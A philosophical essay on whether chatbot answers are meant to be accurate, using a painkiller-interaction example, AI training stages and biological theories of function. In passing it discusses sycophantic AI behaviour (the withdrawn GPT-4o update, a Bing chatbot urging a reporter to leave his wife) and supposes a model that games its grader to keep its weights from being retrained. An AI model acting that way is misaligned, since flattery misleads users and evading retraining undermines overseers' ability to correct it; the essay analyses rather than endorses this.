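# What the Outputs of AI Systems Are For: Users, Accuracy and Systems With Nothing at Stake

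## What the question asks and how language models are trained

Large language models are computer programs that developers train on very large collections of text until the programs can produce fluent text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and many people now ask chatbots the questions they once took to a reference book or a professional. The answers read like statements of fact. Philosophers, linguists and neuroscientists disagree about whether the purpose of these systems is to produce true statements, or whether people only use them for that.

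A user who takes a prescription medicine every day has a headache and asks a chatbot whether she can take a common painkiller with it. The chatbot replies, without hedging, that the two are safe together, and adds a sentence of explanation. What is that answer for, and for whom? She will use it to decide whether to take the painkiller. The company behind the chatbot had its own purposes in offering the service. The program will be the same tomorrow whether she feels better or goes to hospital.

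Sceptics claim that a system with no stake, meaning nothing to gain or lose from what it does, has no internal reason to be accurate. An internal reason is one that comes from the system's own needs or aims rather than from its makers or users. The most ambitious version ties such reasons to survival, since an animal that misjudges its surroundings may die. One reply is that training rewards accurate answers and so makes accuracy something the system is supposed to achieve. Another is that design and use give the system its purpose, as they do for a thermometer, which also has nothing to lose.

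People on all sides tend to confuse being accurate, having been shaped to be accurate, and caring about accuracy. An output is accurate if it matches how the world is. If the two medicines are safe together, the chatbot's answer is accurate whatever its history or motives, and a tossed coin could have given the same answer. Shaping concerns how something came to be the way it is. A manufacturer adjusts a thermometer until it reads correctly, and if it later reads two degrees too high, it still has that history, which is why its owner calls it faulty. Caring is a motive. A pharmacist who lies awake wondering whether she misread a dose cares about accuracy, even if she did misread it. A high score on a medical test therefore shows that a chatbot is accurate on that test, but not whether it was shaped to be accurate or cares about accuracy. The way developers trained it can show whether it was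 shaped to be accurate, but it is much less clear what would show whether it cares.

A thing's function is what it is supposed to do, and it malfunctions when it fails to do that. A wrong answer about the tablets is therefore a malfunction if giving accurate answers is one of the chatbot's functions, but if its only function is to produce likely text, it may give the same wrong answer while working properly.

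### Four places a purpose could come from

An output might get its purpose from the maker's intention, from the user's use, from selection during training, or from the system's own needs.

Some makers state their intentions. Anthropic, for example, published a constitution in January 2026 describing the character it wants its Claude models to have. In it, the company compares the reliance it hopes people can place on AI systems to reliance on "a good doctor, an encyclopedia, or a domain expert". It adds that such trust is appropriate only where the source is reliable and people's trust responds to that reliability. Anthropic also acknowledges a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it brings out in Claude. Its intentions are therefore mixed, and even sincere intentions do not establish what the company managed to build.

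If use alone fixes an output's purpose, each user determines what the output is for. The woman with the headache uses the chatbot's answer as medical information. A novelist might ask the same question to check a plot, get an identical answer, and need it only to seem plausible to readers. If the answer is wrong, it fails the woman but may still serve the novelist well.

One candidate is selection during training, which the philosopher Williams (2025) develops in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* On his account, which draws on work by Nicholas Shea, an outcome counts as a success for a system if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour that led to it. Three processes can do this: natural selection, a behaviour's contribution to the system's own persistence, and learning from feedback. All three have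 shaped animal behaviour. For language models, Williams relies on learning from feedback, so the details of training matter a good deal to the philosophical question.

In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, the linguist Sharoff (2026) argues that language models have no communicative needs of their own, meaning the intentions behind communication. The people who wrote the training texts had such needs, and readers take a model's outputs to express needs as well, but the needs readers perceive can differ from those the writers had. His example is the Microsoft Bing chatbot that in 2023 declared its love to a New York Times reporter and urged him to leave his wife. Sharoff concludes that language models are "not inherently concerned with truth" because they operate within language, which reflects the world only indirectly. He does not base this conclusion on mortality.

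Anthropic recently promised to keep the weights of the models it has deployed (the numbers, set in training, that define each model) for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases such as a legal duty to delete them. If it withdrew a Claude model for giving dangerous advice about medicines, it would store the model rather than delete it. The promise therefore removes one of the few stakes a model might have had. Anthropic made it partly out of concern for the models' wellbeing, though it says it is uncertain whether they have any. In the same document, Anthropic says it hopes Claude "genuinely cares about the good outcome". This shows what the company wants, but does not yet show that Claude cares.

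### From raw text to a chatbot

Developers usually make a chatbot in stages, and the standard for a good output changes from one stage to the next.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, of existing text. Given a stretch of text with the continuation hidden, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then reveals the actual token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make that token more probable after that text. This process repeats an enormous number of times. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Chinese family of models, the larger of which was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Sharoff estimates that a person would need about 56,000 years to read the roughly 500 billion words used to train the much older GPT-3.

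During pretraining, no one grades the model's predictions. They are compared only with the collected text, which people wrote for their own readers. If a forum post in the collection claims that the two medicines mix well, predicting that claim counts as correct whether or not it is true. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and, for a while, hardly anyone hears about it. A model that kept completing "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but still right about what people write, so pretraining would not correct it. Williams accepts that probable continuations are often true, at least when the collection is large and good enough, but pretraining adjusts the model toward probable continuations whether or not they are true.

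This stage produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, describes a base model as knowing a great deal and being able to do almost nothing with it on command. Given the question about the medicines, a base model might continue with four more questions, because lists of questions are common on health websites.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains the base model to answer requests. Developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but it is now scored on how closely it matches the example responses. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), a report on a system that carries out research tasks, gives a typical recipe in which only the tokens in the assistant's replies count towards the score, not those in the instructions or tool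 results. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), "humans or existing models" write the example responses. If the person or program that wrote the response about painkillers got the pharmacology wrong, training rewards the chatbot for making the same mistake.

Reinforcement learning adds a grader, which can be a person, a model or a program. The model being trained writes its own responses, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

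Training for approval, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses a score that reflects what human raters, or a model of them, prefer. In the version described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model produces several responses to a prompt and people rank or compare them. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. Finally, they optimise the chatbot against the reward model, usually with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from where it began. Developers use this method because politeness, tone or safety rarely comes down to one correct response that a model could copy, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out. Comparisons are easy to collect, but as the textbook notes, they may hide how strong a preference is. A rater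 who slightly prefers the warmer of two answers about the painkiller records the same kind of choice as one who rejects an answer because it could kill somebody.

Williams argues that training for approval differs fundamentally from pretraining. Developers may ask raters how helpful, honest and harmless a response is, and when a rater marks down an answer because it is false, its falsehood helps to shape the system. Williams concludes that models trained in this way can acquire tasks that include tracking the truth. This seems right when the rater knows enough to recognize the error. A rater who knows no pharmacology may miss a mistake about a drug, and training then reinforces an answer that only looks correct to her.

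Training for correctness replaces the rater's preference with a check of the answer, for instance against a known solution. Engineers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a method for tasks that require factual correctness, such as mathematics and code generation. A program can compare a final number with the correct one, or run the code against tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing this method because every prompt in the collection allowed an unambiguous check. This avoided the need for a reward model, whose noise might have obscured the signal.

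The medicine question only partly fits this stage. A program could check a bare yes or no against a table of known interactions. It could less easily check the rest of a useful reply, such as whether to ask about her kidneys, how to word a warning about dose, and when to send her to a pharmacist. A developer needs a judge of some kind to assess those parts.

### Who does the scoring now

Laboratory documents from 2025 and 2026 broadly confirm the textbook order of stages described above. OpenAI's May 2025 account of GPT-4o describes a pretrained base model that is fine-tuned and then trained with reinforcement learning. The reward signals cover whether answers are correct, whether they are helpful and safe, and whether users like them, so training can reward both correctness and approval. The relative weights of these signals shape the result. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for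 Claude Opus 5 lists prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning within a text collection of more than 10 trillion tokens. For reasoning and agent work, however, *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference tuning and go straight from a model that follows instructions to reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

The human rater is the most dated part of the textbook picture. When RLHF was new, people were the only workable source of feedback, but Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recounts how quickly that changed as models improved. An earlier Anthropic account of training already described replacing human feedback in the reinforcement learning phase with feedback from a model, which applied written principles to pick the more harmless output. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude ranks possible responses and that the company can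 use these rankings to train later versions. For *Marco DeepResearch*, one commercial model scored every sample and a second, GPT-4.1, rescored the doubtful ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) mentions no human raters in its breakdown of the preference data for OLMo 3, a family of models: 125,000 pairs built with a heuristic, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations.

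*DeepSeek-V4* goes further. Its developers used rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, they wrote rubrics and had the model being trained to answer also judge the answers. They used reinforcement learning to train both skills, with only a small set of human annotations. They trained separate specialists this way for mathematics, coding and other domains, then trained a final model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of them. That last step scores the final model on its agreement with the specialists, so any accuracy it gains there comes indirectly from checks run on them.

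Influences other than graders also shape a model's conduct. Anthropic said in 2026 that the vast majority of its alignment training at the time of Claude 4 was RLHF on chat data, and that it now adds documents in keeping with the constitution, demonstration chats and a more varied set of training environments. A longer version of that work, on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, reports that the model's behaviour improved with training on documents that a language model had written in the style of ordinary pretraining text, including fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably. It also reports that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Such documents could presumably also give a model a disposition to be honest, without any grader having scored an honest answer.

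The woman with the headache has almost no part in this training. She did not write the pretraining text or the model answer, she was not the rater, and the program that checks sums uses no information about her. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from ChatGPT users to shape the model's behaviour, and that it made this feedback an additional reward signal for the April 2025 update. OpenAI withdrew that update within days because the model had become too eager to please, and concluded that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. Before release, it also tries out candidate models on a small number of users and tests their answers to health questions, so a case like hers may well be evaluated then. But if she presses the thumbs-up at all, she does so after reading the answer and before the tablet has had time to take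 effect.

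## The argument that only a system that can perish has reason to be accurate

Suppose the two medicines do interact badly. The woman who asked about them may end up in hospital, while the chatbot that reassured her goes on answering other people's questions. Several philosophers and neuroscientists think this difference goes deep. A living thing can die of getting things wrong, so it has a reason of its own to get them right, and a language model has no such reason. Step by step, the argument runs like this:

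1. A living thing stays in existence only by acting. It has to find food, for example, and avoid becoming food.
2. When it acts on a mistaken view of its surroundings, it puts its existence at risk.
3. So a mistake is bad for the living thing itself, whatever anyone else makes of it.
4. A language model goes on existing whatever it outputs.
5. So nothing a language model outputs is a mistake for the model itself. It can only be a mistake for the people who rely on it.

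Steps 1 to 3 establish at most that a mistake can be bad for whoever makes it because it endangers their life. Step 5 follows only if nothing else can make a mistake bad for its maker, or if everything else that can depends on danger to life. The writers who come closest to this argument defend that missing premise on quite different grounds, and some of them are not really writing about death.

### Versions of the argument

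Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher of the twentieth century, started from metabolism. An organism must constantly take in matter, use it and get rid of what is left, or it dies, whereas a stone can persist without doing anything. Dheur and Saupe, in *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas*, describe this activity as a power that is also a duty, since a living thing that stops doing it ceases to exist. Jonas held that such a being is the purpose of its own activity, because its parts maintain one another and the whole. He also held that the organism in some way registers this, so that it has a point of view from which things go well or badly. A biologist can accept Jonas's account of a bacterium's parts and still doubt that the bacterium has a point of view. Step 3 depends on the organism having one if "bad for the organism" means more than "likely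 to kill it".

In *The Interactivist Model*, the philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard compares an atom with a candle flame. An atom stays as it is unless enough energy hits it, and it can last in isolation. A flame would go out in isolation. It lasts because it helps to keep itself going: its heat melts and vaporises the wax, and the rising air draws in fresh oxygen and carries waste away. Bickhard says that whatever contributes to the stability of such a process serves a function for it. But the flame can only burn, and it can't do anything different if the wax runs out. A bacterium can change what it does: it keeps swimming while it is heading towards more sugar and tumbles when it is heading towards less.

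By this standard, a language model's stored weights look more like the atom. They would last for years on a drive in a cupboard without doing anything, and their survival there does not depend on whether the model's next answer is right.

Philosophers call these views organisational accounts of function. In Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno's version, a part has a function when it helps to maintain an organisation that in turn maintains the part. Bickhard reaches a similar view by tracing what each part of a body relies on. Tissues cannot get oxygen unless blood circulates, and blood cannot circulate unless something pumps it, so the rest of the body depends on the heart to pump blood. A heart that stops pumping is therefore malfunctioning by a standard that comes from the body itself rather than from an outside observer.

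On the main rival to Bickhard's view, kidneys have the function of filtering blood because evolution selected earlier kidneys for doing so. Bickhard distrusts this account, so he wants function to depend on what a system is doing now. He borrows a thought experiment from Ruth Millikan, who defends the rival view. A lion suddenly comes into existence, identical to a zoo lion molecule for molecule. Its heart pumps just as the zoo lion's does, but on the rival view it has no function because the new lion has no evolutionary history. Bickhard objects that having or lacking a function in this sense makes no difference to anything the lion does. If he is right, a language model's training history cannot by itself make its false answers malfunctions either.

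Bickhard, in *Interactivism*, adds the requirement that a system be able to detect its own errors. Otherwise, he argues, it could never learn from them, and he thinks most theories of representation leave such detection unexplained. A frog about to flick out its tongue anticipates, in a minimal sense, that this will get it a fly. If no fly arrives, the anticipation was false, and the frog has found that out without anyone telling it. Bickhard discusses artificial neural networks only briefly, saying that a pattern of activity in one is "just" a trained conversion of inputs into outputs.

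That verdict fits a program that sorts photographs better than it fits current systems that write software. A coding agent makes a change that it predicts will fix a program, runs the tests, gets a failure message and tries something else. This looks much like the case of the frog and the missing fly. Bickhard could reply that a failed test is a failure *for the agent* only if the agent has something to maintain, since on his view even the frog's anticipation can succeed or fail only because the frog maintains itself. That reply is fair, but it means that the ability to detect errors no longer distinguishes frogs from language models, and the argument depends entirely on self-maintenance.

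John Haugeland had a different kind of stake in mind. According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, he said that computers don't give a damn. The notes explain that a computer has no conception of itself, so nothing that happens can raise or lower it in its own eyes. They illustrate a related point about understanding with a story about a man called Khoja, who sees the moon in a well and tries to fish it out with a hook. The hook snags and then breaks free, Khoja lands on his back, and he is proud to see the moon in the sky again. The joke is that he loses his dignity, the only thing he has at stake, without noticing. A machine could presumably lack concern for its own dignity even if someone built it to wear out and die.

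The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, which ties consciousness to life and denies that running the right computation is enough for it. This is a view about experience, though people sometimes count it as a version of the survival argument. It supports step 5 only if we also assume, as many philosophers would, that nothing can be good or bad for a system that has no experiences. If that is true, whether a chatbot can perish matters only as evidence of whether it feels anything.

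Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, come close to step 1 when they write that organisms constantly act to sustain their existence and satisfy their needs and goals. But they criticize current AI because its training is mostly passive, meaning that someone else selects the data instead of the learner gathering it. They acknowledge that a more interactive stage may follow, though it is usually much shorter. Whether a system gathers its own data is a separate question from whether it can perish. An indestructible robot could gather all its own data, and a mortal student can spend a year on textbooks that someone else chose.

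### Systems that pay for their own mistakes

Prakash and Friston (2026) apply the survival argument to chatbots in *The Infinity of the Brain and the Void of the Machine*, a July 2026 essay for *The Montréal Review*. Ayush Prakash is a technology writer. Karl Friston is the neuroscientist behind active inference, the theory that brains predict what they will sense, then either correct the prediction or act to make it come true. The two argue that software is immortal and therefore under no pressure to adapt to the world or to its users, and they call for systems that "pay the price themselves" when they are wrong.

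Both men work for AI companies, as the essay's author notes disclose. Prakash is chief of staff at New Sapience, which is building deterministic systems that supposedly never hallucinate, and Friston is chief scientist at Stanhope AI. New Sapience would benefit if customers lost faith in language models, and the two men propose replacing reinforcement learning with Friston's own theory. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to check its factual claims, some of which are too strong. They claim that current systems never make better decisions after a mistake. That is roughly true of a model's weights during a conversation, but false of the successive models a company trains and releases. For example, OpenAI withdrew its over-agreeable update to GPT-4o in 2025 because people had noticed how it behaved.

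The examples in the essay also point to things other than mortality. Prakash and Friston want machines to carry their mistakes the way a surgeon carries the death of a patient. But the patient is the one who died, so the surgeon's stake is grief or guilt, and a surgeon who felt neither would be just as mortal. When they turn to what a better system would need, they emphasize uncertainty. The system should choose partly by how much it would learn from each option, and it should have a measure of its own confidence. Such a system would be curious, but they do not explain why it would also have to be able to die.

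### From survival to accuracy

Even for animals, the step from staying alive to being right is shakier than it looks. A smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast is often wrong, and most people would still rather have it than one that sleeps through a fire. The same reasoning applies to an animal that hears a rustle in the grass. Suppose that fleeing from nothing costs it 1 unit of energy and lost feeding time, while staying put when there is a predator costs it 100. Let *p* be the probability of a predator, given what the animal has heard. Fleeing then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 1, and staying has an expected cost of *p* × 100. Fleeing is cheaper when

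1 − *p* < 100*p*, that is, when *p* > 1/101.

So the animal should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above about 1 per cent. Suppose there is a predator behind 2 rustles in every 100. An animal that always flees is wrong 98 times and loses 98 units, which is less than the 200 units lost by an animal that always stays and is wrong only twice. In general, if *F* is the loss from a false alarm and *M* is the loss from a miss, the animal should flee when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). When the two losses are equal, this threshold is one half, and the animal should flee only if a predator is more likely than not.

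A defender of the argument can reply that an alarm is an action rather than a belief, so an animal may run even when it knows there is probably nothing there. This reply has some merit, because information does help the animal. Suppose that a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed predator as 100. Among 1,000 rustles, 500 are loud, with a predator behind 19 of them, and 500 are soft, with a predator behind 1. An animal that always flees incurs 980 units of harm. An animal that can tell loud from soft, and flees only from the loud ones, incurs 581, of which 481 come from false alarms and 100 from the one predator it misses. Animals in danger therefore benefit from telling situations apart, but only when the distinction changes what they do. An animal choosing between fleeing and staying would flee whether the risk was 4 per cent or 40, so it gains nothing by knowing which. Even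 for the animal that flees only from loud rustles, 481 of the 500 flights are still false alarms.

If the chatbot faced the same penalties, 100 for each harmful reassurance and 1 for each needless warning, it would do best to tell the woman that the two medicines are unsafe together whenever the chance of a bad interaction was above 1 in 101. Most of those warnings could be false. Telling her that there was a small risk, and how small, would be more accurate, but the penalties give the chatbot no reason to prefer that answer if the blunt one is better at keeping her from taking the tablets.

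Evidence from animals supports some of this. The roundworm *C. elegans* has fewer than 400 neurons. Pezzulo and colleagues analysed recordings from 109 of them in a worm held still, so that the activity could not have been a response to its own movement. The neurons still passed through patterns corresponding to going forwards, reversing and turning. They infer that most of what happens in the worm's nervous system reflects a largely built-in repertoire of movements, and that an animal's internal model need not faithfully represent the world outside. The worm can starve, but it seems to model mainly how worms move.

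The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, describes a harder case for the argument. Some corals reproduce by releasing their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once, in response to cues in the water. If a coral releases them when its neighbours do, some of the eggs will be fertilised; otherwise the eggs and sperm are wasted. The coral never finds out which happened. Godfrey-Smith was commenting on Seth, not writing about AI. He welcomes Seth's biological view of consciousness but objects to the ambitious theory of prediction that Seth attaches to it, on which action serves to reduce surprise.

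The coral still poses two problems for the survival argument. Its timing can be good or bad even though it cannot detect its mistakes, so Bickhard's requirement cannot explain the difference between doing well and doing badly. Also, a coral that spawns on the wrong night is no more likely to die than one that spawns on the right night. If spawning at the wrong time is still an error, the standard must come from something other than the coral's own survival.

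Godfrey-Smith's second animal, the male funnel-web spider, shows the conflict more clearly. He can live in his den for decades, ambushing whatever passes, but to mate he has to go out, where conditions are far less predictable. Seth has answered objections of this kind by pointing out that organisms must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction doesn't keep anything the same. A male who stays in his den survives well but leaves no offspring. Evolution has produced animals that risk their lives when the reward is large enough, so it is odd to make individual survival the source of every standard by which they succeed or fail.

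People can have aims that go beyond their own survival. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, define a goal in the engineer's sense, as a preferred state that a system steers towards, and they place cells, animals and machines on a single continuum according to how large their goals are. A bacterium tracks the sugar around it, while a person may work to stabilise food prices over the coming century, though she will not live to see the result. If she gets the economics wrong, she fails at something she cares about, but she does not die of it. Her reason to be accurate comes from her aims, and she would still have it if she learned she had a month to live.

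Jonas's followers can say that only a mortal creature could have come to care about anything. That may be true, but it is a claim about where caring comes from, and it no longer relies on the link between particular mistakes and the risk of death, which made steps 1 to 3 persuasive. Examples from biology cannot easily support it either, since every creature known to care about anything is alive and will die, so nobody can isolate the effect of mortality.

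### Whether being retrained is a stake

Step 4 is broadly true of a single conversation. A deployed model's weights are normally the same after a bad answer as after a good one, and a company may promise to keep them even after it stops offering the model, as Anthropic has. During training, however, a low-scoring answer does change the weights. Does the model lose something when its weights change?

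A change to a system is a loss for it only if the system was better off before, so the argument still depends on whether anything is good or bad for the system. Recalibrating a thermometer does it no harm, and a child whose teacher corrects her spelling is usually better off. If training removes a system's tendency to reassure people about medicines, the tendency does perish, but it has no more needs than a thermometer does.

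If a model had aims that retraining might thwart, it would have a real stake in keeping them. It would then have reason to give whatever answers left its weights unchanged, and those answers would be accurate only as far as its grader could tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

A better reply on behalf of language models appeals to natural selection, which also works on lineages. A coral does not learn from spawning at the wrong time, but corals that spawn at the right time have more descendants. Developers likewise build on versions that do well and abandon the others. If the coral's timing can be right or wrong because of what happened to its lineage, defenders of the survival argument need to explain why the same could not hold for a lineage of models. If success across a lineage does not count, the coral makes no error by spawning at the wrong time, even though it is alive.

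They could point out that corals reproduce themselves, whereas developers copy models. That difference is real, but it concerns who does the copying and has little to do with death. A stronger answer uses a point that Godfrey-Smith makes against the prediction theorists. Those theorists might say that a coral population, over generations, registers the results that no single coral registers. He replies that "prediction" then becomes a metaphor and, crediting Paul Griffiths, that the theory leaves the behaviour of individuals entirely unconstrained. Similarly, selection over many versions of a model may explain why the current one is usually right about medicines, but it does not follow that the current one has a reason of its own to be right when the woman asks her question. At most, selection gives its answers a standard, which many philosophers think is all that function requires.

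### Whether feedback from outputs closes the loop

An animal sees what its actions do, but in the simplest case a language model gets no feedback on the effects of its answers. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) regard this gap as the main difference between language models and the agents that active inference describes, and they expect developers to close it. They are replying to Pezzulo's group, which held that living things get a sense that things matter from acting on the world and predicting the results. Kulveit and colleagues think this distinction between living things and models may mostly disappear.

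Kulveit and colleagues hold that models already act, since people carry out plans that a model wrote, other software runs on its output, and its text ends up on web pages. They think models lack feedback from these actions. Searching the web or reading earlier messages provides a minimal amount, but doesn't change the model's weights. To close the feedback loop properly, the results of what a model does after release must feed into the training of a later model, which must be similar enough to the earlier one to "self-identify" with it. They describe three ways this could happen, each creating a tighter loop than the last. A model's text may end up on the web and then in the next model's training data, developers may fine-tune later versions on users' conversations, or the model may learn continuously from its own outputs and the responses to them.

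In 2023 they could write that new generations of systems appeared about once a year and mostly learned nothing from what the previous generation had done. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in its 2025 update was close to the second route, so at least one widely used system now learns partly from how users responded to earlier versions. It is much harder to establish whether successive versions of a chatbot identify with one another. If they do not, one system gives the bad answer and another bears the consequences, and it would be odd to say that a single system suffers for its own mistake.

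If the loop does close, a model could reduce the gap between its predictions and what happens either by improving the predictions or by changing the world to fit them. Kulveit and colleagues expect models in a closed loop to learn to do both, because minimising prediction error alone favours neither method. This is a forecast from theory, not an experimental result, but it could plausibly happen with text. Suppose a chatbot tells thousands of people that the two medicines are safe together, some of them repeat this on health forums, and the next model trains on those forums. The claim now predicts what people write better than it did before, although the medicines interact just as they did. Feedback from text alone may therefore entrench a mistake that feedback from the woman's liver would correct.

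### Whether a stake would favour truth or persuasion

The survival argument also leaves out the difference between what an animal perceives and what it signals to others. A hoverfly cannot sting, but it has black and yellow stripes like a wasp's. Its survival depends both on perceiving reasonably accurately where the birds are and on sending them a false signal about itself. A chatbot's answer to the woman is a signal. Even if steps 1 to 3 were sound, they would give a mortal chatbot a reason to find out the truth for its own purposes but not, by themselves, a reason to tell her.

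Whether a system that can perish has reason to be accurate depends on what would cause it to perish. Suppose a company deleted a model whenever users complained enough. The model could avoid complaints by being right, but also by sounding sure of itself or by giving answers too vague for anyone to hold against it later. Being right is safer when users can check the answer, as they can with a train time. But the woman in the example of the two medicines may never connect a bad night with the tablet she took at lunch, so she may not complain even if the answer was wrong.

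Bickhard's candle flame example suggests that something like this already happens in the larger system made up of a company and its chatbot. The chatbot needs electricity and engineers, and the company pays for them partly with money from customers. Answers that keep customers paying therefore help to maintain both the company and the chatbot, so by Bickhard's definition they serve a function for the larger system. But it is the company and the people in it who have something at stake, and their stake depends on what customers will pay for. A pleasing wrong answer keeps customers paying as well as a right one does, until someone discovers the error.

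The over-agreeable GPT-4o update fits this picture, except that it did not last. OpenAI withdrew it because people outside the thumbs-up rating process judged its behaviour by another standard. If the threat of withdrawal counts as a stake, it worked against flattery in that case only because someone at the company was willing to act on complaints that did not show up in the ratings.

To give a machine a stake in accuracy, as researchers who give networks artificial needs have begun to do, its builders would therefore have to make its losses depend on the facts and not on what anyone believes. This is easy for a robot finding its way to a charging point, because its battery will run flat if it fails to get there, whatever anyone believes. For a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, somebody would have to find out what happened to the woman and whether the answer was to blame before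 the machine could incur a loss for its mistake.

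## Whether training or use gives a system a function

A thing can be supposed to be accurate without having any stake in being right. A kitchen thermometer is for measuring temperature, and if it sticks at 25 degrees when the room is at 19, it has malfunctioned. Its owner may turn the heating down and get cold, but the thermometer is no worse off. So the fact that a chatbot has nothing to lose does not by itself show that accuracy is no part of what it is for.

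The thermometer example weakens the sceptic's case less than it may seem. Under the survival argument, a chatbot's false answer can still be a mistake for the people who rely on it, and a thermometer stuck at 25 is likewise a problem only for the people who rely on it. Nobody thinks the thermometer has an internal reason to read 19. The example shows that a thing can have a standard without having a standard of its own, but it leaves open whether a chatbot has either.

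A thermometer is an easy example because the manufacturer, the shop and the owner all want the same thing from it. The chatbot that told the woman her two medicines were safe together was pretrained to produce likely text, then trained to give answers that raters preferred. The company wanted customers, and the woman wanted to know whether to take the painkiller. Philosophers disagree about which facts of this kind can give a thing a function. Their disagreement hardly matters for a thermometer, but whether the chatbot's false answer was a malfunction can depend on which view is right.

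### Accounts of function

Most of the theory of function comes from work on bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a man whose pineal gland cannot secrete melatonin. A doctor would call the gland defective because secreting melatonin is still its function. A theory of function therefore has to explain how a thing can have a function it cannot perform.

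In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that, for both organs and artifacts, the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. Suppose the chatbot tends to give certain answers about medicines, and users learn from them which medicines they can combine. If the developers kept that tendency because it informs users, then informing them is its function.

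However, the formula does not easily account for failure. When the tendency produces a false answer, it does not inform the woman, so it is unclear how informing her can still be its function under the formula. The formula also counts some effects as functions when they are not. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him letting go, his grip lets the current through him and persists because it does. By the formula, the function of his grip is therefore to let the current through. Wright has since added that the effect must be good in some sense, which for natural selection means adaptive.

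Millikan and Karen Neander defend the view, which Bickhard distrusts, that a heart is for pumping blood because natural selection favoured earlier hearts for doing so. Pumping blood is the heart's selected-effect function, and a heart that has stopped still has that function. Neander's definition, written for physiology, requires the effect to have contributed to the fitness of an organism's ancestors and so caused natural selection to favour a genotype. A chatbot has no genotype, so it has no function under this definition.

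Other selected-effect theorists have long held that functions can come from processes besides genetic selection. Millikan includes the selection of ideas and practices that people copy from one another, David Papineau includes learning, and Fred Dretske includes conditioning. Justin Garson argues that a process can count as selection if it retains some things rather than others, even if nothing is copied. If training retained a chatbot's disposition to give true answers about medicines because graders gave such answers higher marks, then on Garson's view the disposition's function is to give true answers, and a false answer is a malfunction.

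Nicholas Shea's account, which Williams drew on in 2025, is wider still. Landau and Keren explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) that, for Shea, functions can arise through learning, design and stabilisation as well as evolution, provided that a system's internal states reliably help guide successful behaviour. The manufacturer's adjustments to a thermometer could count as sources of function, and so could a grader's scores.

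Robert Cummins's causal-role account defines a thing's function as its contribution to what some larger system does, regardless of the thing's history. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) gives the example of a spam filter within an email system. The account's weakness is that it has no basis for counting a breakdown as a failure. If the filter breaks and lets everything through, it contributes something else to the system. The chatbot's answer likewise contributes to the woman's decision to take the tablet, whether the answer is true or false.

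On the most familiar view, people's intentions determine what an artifact is for, though philosophers disagree about whether the designers' or the users' intentions count. Ferrario classifies AI systems by the technical capability that people design them to have, such as predicting the credit risk of individual borrowers. He holds that a system can remain the same system even though retraining changes its internal make-up, if it keeps the same task and criteria of trustworthiness and meets those criteria about as well as before. By this standard, a chatbot's training history matters less than whether it still does the same job.

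A chatbot is harder to classify than a credit scorer, because "answering questions" covers almost anything and its designers may never have thought about these two medicines. But that need not excuse the false answer. A misspelling in a dictionary is an error even if the publisher never looked at that entry, because the publisher meant the whole book to be right.

| Account | What fixes the function | Is the false answer a malfunction? |
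|---|---|---|
| Selected effects, as Neander defines them | Natural selection among an organism's ancestors | No, because a chatbot has no such ancestors |
| Wider selected effects (Garson, Shea) | What training or another such process retained, and why | Yes, if training reinforced answers of this kind for being true |
| Causal role (Cummins) | What the answer contributes to a larger system | No, it only makes a different contribution |
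| Designers' intentions | What the designers meant the chatbot to do | Yes, if they meant it to answer correctly |
| Users' intentions | What the person asking wants from it | Yes for the woman, no for a novelist who needs only a plausible line |

Organisational accounts, which tie function to self-maintenance, would condemn the false answer only if true ones helped to keep the chatbot going.

Friston's theory, which he and Prakash used against chatbots, fits the selected-effect accounts better than one might expect. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle*, argue that any system that keeps itself stable in the way Friston describes has a function in Millikan's sense. They do not claim that everything with such a function keeps itself stable in that way. Self-preservation may therefore be one way to get a function, while a thing that does nothing to preserve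 itself can get one in another way.

### Parts that nobody designed

A watchmaker can explain what each spring in a watch is for, because she put it there to do something. Engineers choose a language model's overall structure and how to train it, but training sets the billions of numbers inside, and the engineers mostly don't know what a given part does. The philosopher Hurshman argued in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the components of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work.

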